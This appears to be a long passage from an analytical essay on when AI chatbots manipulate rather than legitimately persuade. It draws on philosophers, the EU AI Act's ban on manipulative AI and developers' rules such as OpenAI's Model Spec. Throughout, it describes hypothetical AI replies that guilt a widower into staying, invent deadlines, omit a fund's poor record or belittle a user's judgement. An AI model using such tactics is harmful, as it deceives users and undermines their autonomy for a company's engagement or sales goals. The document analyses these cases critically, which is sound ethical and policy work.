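The trickery account asks what the influencer believes is ideal for the target. A language model may have no such beliefs, which suggests the following argument:

1. Manipulation requires intent.
2. Language models have no intentions.
3. Therefore, language models cannot manipulate.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one of them.

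Noggle makes a good case that manipulation requires intent. If it didn't, people could often manipulate others unknowingly, and it makes little sense to prohibit something people can't tell they are doing. Intent also explains why the same appeal to pity can be manipulative from one speaker and acceptable from another.

Under Noggle's version, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't manipulating anyone, because the racist thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this awkward consequence and condemns the racist for his racism rather than for manipulation.

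Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, finds this implausible. He imagines a racist school principal who speaks with elaborate condescension to a student from an oppressed group. The principal wants her to fear his own group and stop thinking clearly, but on Noggle's account he may not be manipulating her, because he sincerely believes this is ideal for her. Werner's most extreme character is Egon, who believes other people are in their ideal state when they are most useful to Egon. On Noggle's account, Egon can lie to them and play on their feelings as much as he likes without manipulating them.

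Werner thinks Noggle's account is also too broad. Suppose the principal is helpful and encouraging to the student one day out of professional habit, even though he believes this is bad for her. Noggle seems committed to saying that he is manipulating her. This example is weaker, because Noggle could answer that someone who acts out of habit isn't trying to lead anyone astray.

Egon is a useful comparison for a chatbot that a company has trained purely to keep people talking. If we treated the training goal as the chatbot's ideal for its users, the ideal user would never leave, and begging a widower not to go to bed would bring him closer to that ideal. Using the company's ideals instead may not help, if its managers sincerely believe that everyone benefits from long conversations with a chatbot.

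However, Werner's examples suggest only that the influencer's own ideals are a poor standard. They don't refute the first premise, because a definition could require intent and still judge the effects of the influence by an objective standard. For example, the philosopher Jason Hanna defines at least some manipulation as intentional influence that makes someone's deliberation worse.

People who manipulate without meaning to challenge the premise more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Kate Manne's example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem to be a manipulative attempt to make them feel guilty, although Joan doesn't consciously intend this. Marcia Baron argues that manipulators need only aim to get someone to do what they want and be reckless about how they do it, and that they may not be aware of this aim.

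Barnhill's definitions of manipulation also differ on intent. Her workshop draft defines it as "intentionally" influencing someone in the relevant way, but her published 2014 definition, as the encyclopedia quotes it, omits that word.

Klenk weakens the requirement further by suggesting that a function can take the place of an intention. If a video site's "watch next" suggestion exists to keep people watching, rather than to show them why a video is worth their time, it is manipulative whether or not anyone meant to manipulate. This lets the definition apply to software, but Klenk acknowledges that it risks counting all generative AI as manipulative. If a model merely produces likely text, then nothing it writes has the function of revealing reasons, not even a correct comparison of two funds' fees.

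His requirement that the influence have a goal helps a little, because a plain answer to a factual question may not be meant to change what anyone does. Training may also matter, because if a developer rewards a model for explanations that let users check its claims, revealing reasons is arguably part of the model's function.

The second premise is harder to assess. Klenk reports that people generally think AI systems lack intentions, although recent models have revived the debate. But the argument depends on a stronger claim, that models also lack anything that could function as an intention.

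When a person tries to make someone feel guilty, that intention explains their choice of words. Training can explain an AI system's choice of words in a similar way. The encyclopedia describes a hypothetical algorithm that tests different content and notifications on a platform's users and keeps whatever increases a target behaviour, such as time spent there. Suppose one notification reads, "Your companion has been crying since you left." Even if no employee chose it, the algorithm keeps it because people who see it come back, and would drop it if they didn't.

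Klenk wrote in early 2024 that applications such as ChatGPT couldn't yet adjust their output towards goals like this. Researchers have since moved in that direction. Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, trained a model to pick out persuasive replies.

Training incentives are an imperfect substitute for intent. A company may reward a model for long conversations, but that doesn't prove the reward caused a particular reply, such as "You're leaving already?" The model could have learned that reply from human conversations in its training data. Training two versions of the model, one with the reward and one without, would be more informative. If only the version trained with the reward produced such replies, the incentive would explain them in much the same way that a motive explains what a person says.

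Even if both premises are true, they show only that the model isn't a manipulator. Someone could still use it to manipulate people. A fraudster who gets a chatbot to write messages that seem to come from a parent's distressed child is manipulating the parent, and a company that instructs its companion app to make users feel guilty about leaving is manipulating those users.

Carelessness is harder to classify. Klenk discusses software that shows visitors different versions of a web page and automatically adopts the most successful one. A shop owner who uses it may never look at the winning version, which could make it easy to sign up for something and hard to cancel. She isn't a manipulator on Noggle's original account, because she didn't intend to trick anyone, but she is on Klenk's, because she wanted the sales and didn't care how the page produced them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy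 describes a similar proposal that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer didn't take enough care to prevent it from influencing users in manipulative ways.

That leaves systems whose designers took reasonable care and couldn't have foreseen what the system would do. Some philosophers would say that such a system manipulates only in a loose sense, or that its influence is "manipulation-like". Either way, the effect on the widower who stays up talking is the same. If the company learns about the replies that keep him talking and leaves them in place because they work, the company itself meets Klenk's definition.

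## What makes persuasion legitimate

Calling a company's conduct manipulative doesn't settle whether it was wrong, because some manipulation may be legitimate. People who sort messages by type often seem to assume an argument like this one:

1. Influence is legitimate when, and only when, it leaves a person able to accept or reject it on the reasons.
2. Rational persuasion leaves people able to do this.
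3. The type of an argument settles whether it leaves people able to do this.
4. Therefore, the type of an argument settles whether using it was legitimate.

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 3, and premise 2 specifies which type of argument passes the test. The words "and only when" are necessary because without them an argument that failed the test might still be legitimate on other grounds.

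### Freedom to weigh the reasons

Premise 1 reflects the common idea that leaving people free to weigh the reasons respects them as people who can think. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so they will use a bad reason if it persuades the target.

The premise is too strict, however. A playwright does nothing wrong by making an audience weep without giving them a reason to, and neither does a footballer who tricks a defender into going the wrong way. Shlomo Cohen adds the everyday case of putting an insecure person at ease so a conversation can go on. Someone who accepts the premise could limit it to influence on serious beliefs and decisions, which would exclude most of these cases.

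It may also be too permissive. Suppose a man uses accurate figures to show a cashier that her employer would never notice £50 missing from the till. She can weigh his argument and refuse. He reasons with her fairly, but he shouldn't be encouraging theft. Premise 1 still holds in this case if legitimacy concerns only how someone influences the listener, but then an argument can be legitimate even though nobody ought to make it.

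### When giving reasons is disrespectful

Premise 2 seems hard to deny. Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, treats offering people reasons on moral matters as an essential way of recognising that they are rational. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that it can also be a way of treating them as if they weren't. On his account, offering reasons can be paternalistic when three things are true:

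- The persuader is motivated by distrust of the other person's ability to recognise or weigh the reasons.
- Offering the reasons conveys that distrust.
- The persuader intrudes on a matter that is the other person's to decide.

*Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (Mitchell and Douglas, 2024) gives the example of Bertha, who has just found out that she is pregnant and doesn't know whether to have an abortion. The decision isn't urgent, and she wants to think about it alone first. Alice, an acquaintance, hears the news and immediately argues forcefully for one option. Her reasons are good, but Bertha hasn't asked for them.

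Alice's timing is part of the problem. Tsai compares such cases to a philosophy teacher giving an opinion before the students have had a chance to think about the question. Mitchell and Douglas think it may be even more disrespectful to argue once Bertha has decided, because this implies that she has already got it wrong. Alice and Bertha's relationship matters too, since a close friend who knows what Bertha values could say things that Alice can't.

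Philosophers who agree that Alice acts badly disagree about why. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect*, a reply to Tsai, argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will rather than in undermining the value of her life. On that view, Alice's argument would be fine if Bertha had asked for it. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, that is because it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve what they come to believe or know.

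The case doesn't clearly refute premise 2, because Bertha can still reject Alice's reasons. If being "able" to reject an argument means only that nothing prevents it, the case is consistent with premise 2 but counts against premise 1, since Bertha was free to weigh the reasons and Alice wronged her anyway. Mitchell and Douglas use "able" in a more demanding sense. They say Alice makes it harder for Bertha to decide by her own values and in her own time, which counts against premise 2. On either reading, nothing in Alice's argument itself shows that she should have kept quiet.

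Another of their cases is more damaging. Charles wants to know whether a shop is open. Daphne has just seen that it is closed, but she wants him to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this hour, that the sign in the window says so, and that none of the regular customers he has talked to today mentioned a closure. All of this is true and is evidence that the shop is open.

Mitchell and Douglas count this as rational persuasion, even though Charles ends up walking to a closed shop, because it meets four conditions that they consider sufficient: Daphne brings Charles to a belief, she does so only by giving him reasons, he believes it because he recognises those reasons, and she intends all of this.

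If we say that misleading people is never rational persuasion, we can keep premise 2, but we have to give up premise 3. An argument would then count as rational persuasion only when the speaker isn't holding back the decisive fact, and we couldn't tell whether it did without knowing what the speaker knows. The standard argument requires a type of persuasion that we can recognise from what the speaker says and that also guarantees fair treatment. Daphne's case suggests that no such type exists.

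### The same argument with different verdicts

Daphne is trying to deceive, but Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, asks about people who leave things out to support what they sincerely think is true. For example, Anna is defending abortion rights to Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that he would probably count against her position, but she doesn't mention them because she thinks they would mislead him.

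Anna gives Bob true premises for a conclusion she believes, but she decides in advance which facts he will get to reason with. Breakey calls this *rational manipulation*, but only if Bob has no compelling reason to expect it. A barrister who leaves out the same kind of fact isn't manipulating the jury, because jurors know that barristers argue for one side and that court rules exclude some evidence. The same argument, with the same omissions, can therefore be manipulative when one person makes it and not when another does.

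Every argument leaves something out, so Anna might say she had to choose what to omit. Breakey accepts this when time is short, and he doesn't object to putting the most important points first. The excuse fails in a long conversation if Anna has time to mention the facts but avoids them because of what Bob might conclude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudging with the example of a man on a crowded train. He can't help bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just before it closes.

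Emotional appeals pose the opposite problem for premise 3, because an argument of a suspect type can leave someone better able to respond to reasons. A driver may know the statistics on texting while driving and still pick up her phone. She learns nothing new from a photograph of a crash, but it may make her give the risk its proper weight. If her fear passes the three checks for emotional appeals, the fact that the photograph appeals to fear is no reason to reject it.

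Premise 3 is safest for types such as "false information" and "threat", but an annotator who applies one of those labels has judged a fact about the world or the speaker's conduct as well as the form of the argument.

### Process harm and outcome harm

*Outcome harm* is damage from the belief or action that influence produces. Suppose an honest adviser gives her client a full comparison of two pension funds, and the one he chooses collapses after a fraud that nobody could have foreseen. He has suffered outcome harm, but she didn't wrong him. *Process harm* is the wrong done to someone by the way they are influenced. An adviser who lies to get a client into a fund does process harm even if the fund doubles in value.

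Mitchell and Douglas list five features that can make influence wrong:

- It interferes with someone's autonomy.
- It leads the person into a mistake.
- It treats the person as less than a moral or rational equal.
- It leads to harm.
- It comes from someone without the standing to influence the person in that way.

Only the fourth is about outcomes. Taken literally, it would count against the honest adviser too, so presumably the harm must be one she could have foreseen. The list isn't meant to be complete, and a stronger consideration can outweigh any of the five.

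Process harm explains why people object to influence that benefits them. Philosophers mostly reject the view that manipulation is wrong only when it hurts its target, since nobody thinks that showing nudges help people settles the argument about them. It is harder to say what the process harm consists of. The usual answer is a loss of autonomy. Sarah Buss objects that manipulated people still make their own choices, and that manipulators rely on them doing so. Massimo Renzo agrees, but thinks this is what makes manipulation wrong, because the manipulator uses another person's capacity to reason for the manipulator's own ends.

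Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is not a special kind of wrong, and that when it is wrong, it violates some other right. If she is correct, it is more useful to ask which right a chatbot's reply violated than whether the reply was manipulative. But it is hard to find a plausible right for every case. A right not to be lied to covers the false deadline in the fifth retirement reply, but it is less clear what right a companion app violates with "One more thing".

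### Whether "manipulative" already means "wrong"

A *moralised* definition makes wrongness part of a word's meaning. If "murder" means wrongful killing, for example, it makes no sense to ask whether a murder was acceptable. Likewise, if manipulation means wrongful influence, we must decide that a reply was wrong before we can call it manipulative. A *non-moralised* definition identifies manipulation by other facts, and whether it is wrong must be argued separately.

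The philosopher Allen Wood prefers non-moralised definitions of "manipulation" because they let moral argument start from checkable facts instead of from approval or disapproval. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) contrasts this with Marcia Baron's view that a good theory should explain the word's negative tone. A middle course is to define manipulation by a feature we already have reason to dislike, such as deception. Defining it as influence that circumvents, exploits or impairs judgement roughly does this, although "exploits" comes close to being a moral verdict.

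The choice between a moralised and a non-moralised definition affects how to interpret a study's results. Suppose a study finds that 20% of a chatbot's replies are manipulative. If the definition is moralised, this means that a fifth of the replies are wrong, and the annotators must have made that moral judgement. With a non-moralised definition, the 20% are replies that have a certain feature, and some of them may be acceptable.

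How many cases of manipulation are acceptable depends on how strong the objection to manipulation is. Some philosophers think manipulation is always wrong to some extent but that other considerations can outweigh this, as when an interrogator manipulates a suspect to find a hidden bomb. Others think it is only presumptively wrong, and that in some settings the presumption doesn't apply, so there is no wrong to outweigh. Baron combines the two views. Cohen argues that manipulation isn't even typically bad, and that we think it is because the extreme cases come to mind first.

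### Manipulating people for their own good

A woman has left an abusive partner after long thought. One evening she is tempted to go back, and a friend makes her feel guilty about letting down the people who helped her leave. Suppose this is manipulation and it works.

The friend has a good case, because the manipulation protects a decision the woman made for herself and so may leave her more in control of her life than she would be without it. The stakes are also high. Cholbi (2016) thinks it would be remarkable if paternalism were impermissible merely for being paternalistic, even when it could do enormous good. Breakey, who thinks rational manipulation is usually wrong, concedes that rare, urgent cases may be exceptions.

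On the other side, it would have been better if the friend could have helped her without manipulation, which suggests that the manipulation is still a wrong even if the danger outweighs it. Renzo argues that benevolent manipulators still impose a goal of their own, because they adopt the other person's happiness as their goal without leaving her free to decide whether and how to pursue it.

Breakey adds some practical objections to suppressing evidence for someone's benefit. People tend to overrate their own rationality, so they will often be wrong about when others need steering. Someone who holds a belief only because evidence was hidden from them may abandon it when they find that evidence. And people who discover the suppression may stop trusting a source that would otherwise have been useful to them.

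The friend's conduct seems justified if the danger is real and honest persuasion has failed. Few benevolent manipulators meet both conditions. An assistant that shames smokers into quitting may be pursuing a goal they share, but it could instead explain the risks, help them plan, and remind them of their own reasons for quitting. Its developer is also choosing a policy for many strangers, some of whom will smoke more if shamed, whereas the friend is responding to one woman she knows.

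Consent affects whether persuasion is legitimate. If a smoker asks the assistant to be merciless whenever he mentions cigarettes, the assistant is carrying out his decision when it replies harshly. He should still be able to change his mind, and the assistant should treat "stop it" as a change of mind even if he says it on a bad day.

### Six criteria

If the type of argument doesn't determine whether persuasion is legitimate, other facts about the influence must. Objections from philosophers and critics of AI suggest six criteria, each of which gives the wrong answer in some cases.

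*Truthfulness* requires persuaders to say only what is true, or at least what they have good grounds to believe. It rightly excludes the invented statement from 500 experts in the AI-written case for AI companions. But it also allows true statements that mislead. In *A Too Intimate Internet*, Mitchell (2024) imagines telling a driver, correctly, that the station is at the end of the next road, without adding that the road is one-way and cars can't reach the station from there. The speaker is tricking the driver if they know this and want the driver to miss the train.

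Under the *relevance* criterion, whatever moves the person should bear on the decision. This explains why Jack is wrong to remind Jill that she might lose her job when they are only deciding whose family to visit. But the criterion is too strict when applied to a surgeon who asks a frightened patient about his dog before explaining an operation. The dog is irrelevant to the decision, but the patient may follow the explanation better if he is calmer.

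*Openness about aims and sponsors* means that people can tell what the persuader wants and who is paying. An assistant that recommends a mattress because the manufacturer pays a commission fails this test if it doesn't disclose the commission, even if the mattress is good. An anonymous leaflet that sets out a government's own figures on deaths in custody also fails, though its author may be hiding only from the police, and readers can check the figures without knowing who wrote it.

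A persuader meets the criterion of *responsiveness* if it takes objections seriously and gives up arguments that turn out to be bad. A companion app that answers every goodbye with another plea fails this criterion. A printed warning on a bottle of bleach also fails it, because it can't answer anyone, but the warning is still legitimate. A chatbot can answer every objection fluently and still fail the criterion because it is never willing to concede one.

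One criterion is *service to the person's interests*, meaning that the influence is good for its target. This explains the objection to a lender that uses accurate, relevant information to talk people into loans they can't repay. However, an honest appeal for famine relief leaves donors with less money, and hardly anyone thinks such an appeal is legitimate only if giving makes the donor better off.

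The last criterion is *endorsement*, meaning that the person would approve of the influence on learning how it worked. Rational manipulation fails Breakey's closely related "sunlight test" because it can't work if the listener understands and consents to it. Endorsement handles the case of Gorin's would-be liar well, because you would object on learning why he gave his arguments, although they are sound and relevant and may even do you good.

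Endorsement fails as a test of legitimacy when the influence has changed the standards by which a person judges it. Noggle mentions Jim Jones's People's Temple as a clear case of manipulation that worked through people's tendency to follow the crowd. A devoted member who learned exactly how the group had won her over might still have been grateful. Asking what she would have said before she joined is a better test, but it can wrongly rule out a good teacher's methods that people would have refused at first but later appreciate.

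These criteria don't work well as a points system, because meeting several doesn't always make up for failing one, and how much each matters depends on the context. A lie about a deadline doesn't become legitimate by being relevant, open and good for the user. It hardly matters that the warning label on a bottle of bleach can't respond to the reader, but in a conversation, unresponsiveness can be the main problem.

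### The same argument from a friend and from an AI system

A friend of ten years could reasonably say, "You've been miserable in that job since March. Hand in your notice." The same words are more troubling from an assistant that has stored seven months of a user's complaints and offers them unprompted while helping with a spreadsheet, even if they are just as true.

One difference is the persuader's standing. Patricia Greenspan suggests that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of a relationship. Those terms are unclear between a person and an assistant, but a user who asks for advice gives the assistant some standing, at least on the matter they raised. Mitchell and Douglas say that if Bertha went looking for information, she would signal that she was ready to hear from others. But they think a stranger might be the wrong person to persuade her on an intimate matter.

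#### Scale

Sending a sound argument to a million people doesn't make it a worse argument for any one of them. Scale mainly increases outcome harm. Mitchell and Douglas imagine someone who collects every piece of genuine evidence against human-caused climate change and publishes it without the much larger body of evidence on the other side. Even if only a small proportion of readers accept the conclusion, that can be a lot of people.

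The collection may also have an effect without convincing anyone. In an experiment by Sander van der Linden and colleagues, people saw the claim that 97% of climate experts accept human-caused climate change and the claim that 31,000 supposed scientists had signed a petition disputing this. The two claims cancelled out, and people's estimates of the scientific consensus ended up about where they had started.

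People can also offset one friend's slanted view by talking to friends who see things differently. This works less well if millions of people consult the same assistant, because they may all pick up the same slant.

#### Personalisation

Friends often tailor their arguments, usually by leaving out what doesn't matter to you. Mitchell describes a politician, Peter, who makes only honest, evidence-based arguments but uses software to show each voter just the ones most likely to persuade them, so someone who would hate his transport policy hears only about schools.

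Mitchell relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that speakers should be as informative as the purpose of a conversation requires. Voters assume that Peter is following this principle and has told them the main things he stands for. Lack of space doesn't excuse him, because his campaign repeatedly shows people the same few arguments and could have used those slots for the others. His fault is that he chooses arguments by whether they will work, rather than by what voters would want to know, which is how a good friend would choose.

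This objection doesn't depend on personalisation being very effective. Tailoring added very little to persuasion in Hackenburg's 2025 experiments, and Mitchell and Douglas report mixed evidence on targeted ads. In a study of Facebook ads before the 2018 midterm elections in Texas, the ads had almost no effect on turnout overall, but ads about abortion raised women's turnout by 1.86 percentage points in competitive districts.

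#### Unequal knowledge

Doctors know more than their patients, but this alone doesn't make their advice illegitimate. We rely on their duty to use that knowledge for our benefit. Problems arise when two people understand their relationship differently. In Breakey's example, someone buying a car from their best friend may expect frank advice but get a sales pitch.

An AI assistant can be in the same position as the car-selling friend when its user thinks of it as an adviser but the company that runs it thinks of it as a shop. The user then has no compelling reason to expect it to leave out reasons not to buy, so by Breakey's standard an omission that would be ordinary in an advertisement could be manipulative. A plain statement that the assistant earns commission would help, but only if users notice it and the rest of the conversation doesn't sound like impartial advice.

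The worst cases combine all three. Mitchell and Douglas return to Bertha and suppose she isn't asking anyone for an opinion yet, in person or online. But her browsing matches the profile of someone considering an abortion, so a platform shows her videos by Alice, who is now an online celebrity. The arguments in the videos may all be good, but Bertha also feels she knows Alice, who has never heard of her.

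Mitchell and Douglas leave open whether software can itself be a wrongful persuader, or whether only the people who make or distribute the content can be. None of the three differences automatically makes an argument illegitimate, but they weaken the conditions that make a friend's persuasion acceptable, such as having other people to consult and knowing roughly what the friend wants. A developer can restore some of those conditions, and an assistant that sets out the opposing case on request may be fairer than many friends.

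### Verdicts on the six retirement messages

The user asked, "Should I move my retirement savings into this fund?" The table shows how well each reply meets the six criteria. The user hasn't had a chance to object yet, so the responsiveness entries describe whether the reply makes objecting easier or harder.

| Reply | Truthful | Relevant | Open about aims and sponsors | Responsive | In the user's interests | User would endorse it | Verdict |
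|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sourced fees | Yes, if the documents match | Yes | Unknown | Easy to check and dispute | Probably, if the funds are otherwise alike | Probably | Legitimate, unless there is a hidden sponsor |
| 2. True but selective return | Yes, taken alone | Yes, but incomplete | Unknown | Leaves out the best objection | Doubtful | No | Illegitimate |
| 3. "Most people your age" | Unknown | Weakly | Unknown | No effect | Unknown | Only if it is true | Legitimate if true, but a poor reason |
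| 4. The cold room | States no facts | To saving, but not to this fund | Unknown | No effect | Unknown | Some would | Probably illegitimate here |
| 5. False deadline | No | Only if it were true | No, it disguises an attempt to hurry the user | Leaves little time to object | Unknown, but haste is risky | No | Illegitimate |
| 6. "Bad with money" | Probably exaggerated | To getting advice, but not to this fund | Unknown | Discourages objections | Unknown | Probably not | Illegitimate |

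The first reply shows that legitimacy depends heavily on openness. Suppose the fund's owner pays the assistant's developer, and a third fund charges only 0.1%. Everything in the reply would still be true, relevant and easy to check, and switching might still save the user money. But the user would probably feel cheated on learning why the assistant didn't mention the third fund.

The second reply passes the truthfulness test but fails the endorsement test, and here endorsement is the better guide. The user asked for advice and would expect to hear about a poor ten-year record that the assistant had already retrieved. Mentioning it would have taken only one more sentence, so keeping the reply short doesn't justify leaving it out. Mitchell and Douglas also count carelessly leading someone into a mistake as a wrong, so the verdict doesn't depend on proving that the omission was deliberate.

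The criteria give more similar results for "Most people your age have switched" than the classification schemes did. If true, the statement gives the user a little information, since thousands of savers may have noticed something, but it doesn't show whether they were right or whether their circumstances resemble the user's. It would be harmless if the assistant mentioned it alongside the fees. It is weak advice on its own, but a user who knows that the assistant has no other reason to give can easily ignore it.

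The cold room is the hardest case. Truthfulness doesn't help us judge it, because the reply only describes something for the user to imagine. Fear of poverty in old age is a good reason to save, but the user is already saving and wants to know which fund to choose. The reply would be easier to defend if the user had said they planned to spend the whole pension on a boat. Some users might still be glad the reply frightened them, which would count in its favour under endorsement, but that isn't a reason to pick this fund.

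If the user really does make terrible decisions about money and the fund is ideal, letting the assistant decide would be good for the user, but the last reply still fails by almost every other standard. "You have always been bad with money, let me decide" meets all of Tsai's conditions for paternalism: it reflects distrust of the user's judgement, expresses that distrust, and takes over the user's decision. It also gives no reason for choosing the fund. If the user had written, "I'm hopeless at this, please just pick one," the assistant could reasonably have recommended a fund and explained why, without the insult.

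## How laws and developers' rules draw the line

An assistant that falsely tells a saver they must decide by midnight on Friday is acting illegitimately, but it may not be breaking the European Union's main AI law, the AI Act. The Act bans manipulative AI only when the manipulation causes significant harm or is likely to. AI developers have also written their own rules, some of which forbid manipulation whether or not it harms anyone.

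### The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It makes it illegal to market, put into service or use an AI system when all of these conditions hold:

1. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
2. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. They do this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
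4. The person takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
5. The result is significant harm to that person or to others, or a reasonable likelihood of it.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets each condition. They don't bind the courts. The Commission favours a narrow reading of the ban because the fines for breaking it are the highest in the Act.

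*Subliminal* techniques influence people without their awareness. Most of the Commission's examples are images or sounds too brief or faint to notice, which a text-only chatbot can't produce. But the Commission also lists misdirection, which means drawing attention to some content so that people miss the rest. A chart that showed a fund's good years in large type and its bad years in a footnote might qualify.

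The Act doesn't define *purposefully manipulative* techniques. The Commission takes them to be those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, typically by exploiting cognitive biases or psychological vulnerabilities. The ban includes influence that people notice but can't resist, so an open guilt trip could count. *Deceptive* techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to commit fraud.

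According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban as first proposed covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments by the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones. The proposal therefore resembled the view that manipulation bypasses reason, while the final text also covers trickery and some kinds of pressure.

According to the Commission, the ban can apply even if neither the developer nor the company using the system meant to manipulate anyone, although the word "purposefully" suggests that someone has to intend it. The Commission points out that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because they win better ratings from the people whose feedback trains it. The Commission's reading is close to Klenk's suggestion that a function can take the place of an intention.

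The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulative behaviour if the developer has taken appropriate precautions. It makes a similar allowance for chatbots that state falsehoods by accident, but this allowance is weaker when a company deploys the chatbot in a sensitive area such as health or elections.

Either a manipulative objective or a manipulative effect is enough for the ban to apply. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer builds a wellness chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and pushes them to exercise without rest or water. If a heart attack is a foreseeable result and the developer has done nothing to prevent it, the ban applies despite the developer's good intentions.

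The Commission borrows its test for a material distortion from EU consumer law, under which a practice must be likely to affect the decision of an average, reasonably well-informed consumer. Nobody has to prove that a particular customer's behaviour changed. The EU's Court of Justice has also held that accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts people's decisions, so a company can't defend itself just by showing that each statement was true. When a system tailors its messages to one person, the average consumer may be a poor guide, and authorities can consider the effect on that individual instead.

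Interfering with how people form opinions can count as impairing their ability to decide. But the article also requires a decision and a harm, so talking someone into a conspiracy theory wouldn't break the ban unless it was likely to lead them to do something seriously harmful.

The requirement of significant harm probably excludes more cases than any other. The Commission counts physical, psychological and financial harm, and considers how severe and lasting it is, how many victims there are, how vulnerable they are, and whether small effects accumulate. It also says the effect on individuals must always be significant, which suggests that costing a million people £5 each wouldn't be enough.

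The guidelines mention two companion apps that differ mainly in how likely they are to cause serious harm. One uses emotional cues to make its users dependent, which could lead to suicidal behaviour, among other consequences. The other also uses human-like features to keep users engaged, but it doesn't otherwise manipulate them and isn't likely to cause serious harm, so the ban doesn't cover it. A single "one more thing" message would hardly count as significant harm, but keeping a grieving man up every night for months might.

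A related ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to decide. The Commission says loneliness isn't a vulnerability of this kind, so the widower would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a) unless the app exploited his age.

### Lawful persuasion

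The Commission describes manipulation as mostly covert, leading people to decisions they might not make if fully aware of what was influencing them. Persuasion can appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it is open about the system's objectives, provides relevant and accurate information, and helps people evaluate that information freely.

In the Commission's examples, a system persuades if it analyses customers' emotions, with their knowledge, to give them better support, but manipulates if it secretly infers their emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. Even subliminal techniques can be acceptable, as when a language app uses them openly on people who have consented. The types of argument in the messages play no part in these examples, and two identical offers could be judged differently depending on what the customer knew.

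The Commission adds that persuasion aligns the interests of both parties, which is harder to accept. A used-car seller wants a high price and the buyer wants a low one, yet the seller can describe the car honestly without manipulating the buyer.

A large gap also separates lawful persuasion, as the Commission describes it, from what the Act bans. The guidelines give the example of a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission thinks the ban doesn't apply, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. That reasoning addresses concerns about harmful outcomes but not objections to the way the chatbot influences people.

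EU consumer law covers part of the gap. It has no threshold of significant harm, and it forbids businesses to rush customers by falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. It is therefore a better remedy than Article 5(1)(a) for the false deadline in the retirement example, at least if a business is behind the message.

It is still unclear how strictly authorities will apply the AI Act's ban. National market surveillance authorities enforce it, and anyone with grounds to think a company has broken it can complain to them. As of late 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a), and the Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the ban.

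### The Code of Practice

The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage *systemic risks*, roughly those that could affect the public on a large scale. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a voluntary way to comply. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that signatories must always assess, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The others are cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

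An appendix to the Code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The means it lists include persuasion as well as deception and personalised targeting. A model that argues fairly could therefore still add to this risk if someone could use its arguments to distort what many people believe or do.

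For each risk, a developer that signs the Code has to:

1. Write scenarios of how the model could cause the harm.
2. Gather evidence, test the model and estimate the risk.
3. Compare the estimate with criteria for acceptable risk that the developer has set and justified.
4. Add safeguards if the risk is too high, and assess it again.

The developer does this at least once before releasing the model, reports to the Commission's AI Office and keeps monitoring afterwards. Because developers choose their own criteria, one company could release a model that another would hold back, even if both had measured the same ability to manipulate.

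### Three developers' rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI sets the limits, developers who build products on its models give instructions within those limits, and users give instructions within both. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it doesn't want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative because it values human autonomy.

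The firmest rule on manipulation in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bars people from using the models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. The blogger thezvi compared the new version with the old one in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the red lines unchanged. The rule clearly covers a covert campaign aimed at thousands of voters. It is less clear whether it covers a man who wants help making his sister feel guilty, since he is targeting only one person.

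Other rules concern the model's own conduct. When OpenAI introduced the February 2025 version, it said that models should avoid steering users to further an agenda. The new version keeps objectivity as a firm default, though users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the model shouldn't infer that they want one from what it thinks they want to hear. For example, if a user once mentioned being a committed Democrat, a later answer about a Supreme Court decision should still give both sides.

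Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case in which the model has to persuade someone. A user tells it to get an airline to waive a $150 flight-change fee by any means necessary. The airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model may not invent a death in the family, and has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user will pay. An invented death would appeal to pity, but it is wrong because it is false. Presumably the model could mention a real death if the user agreed.

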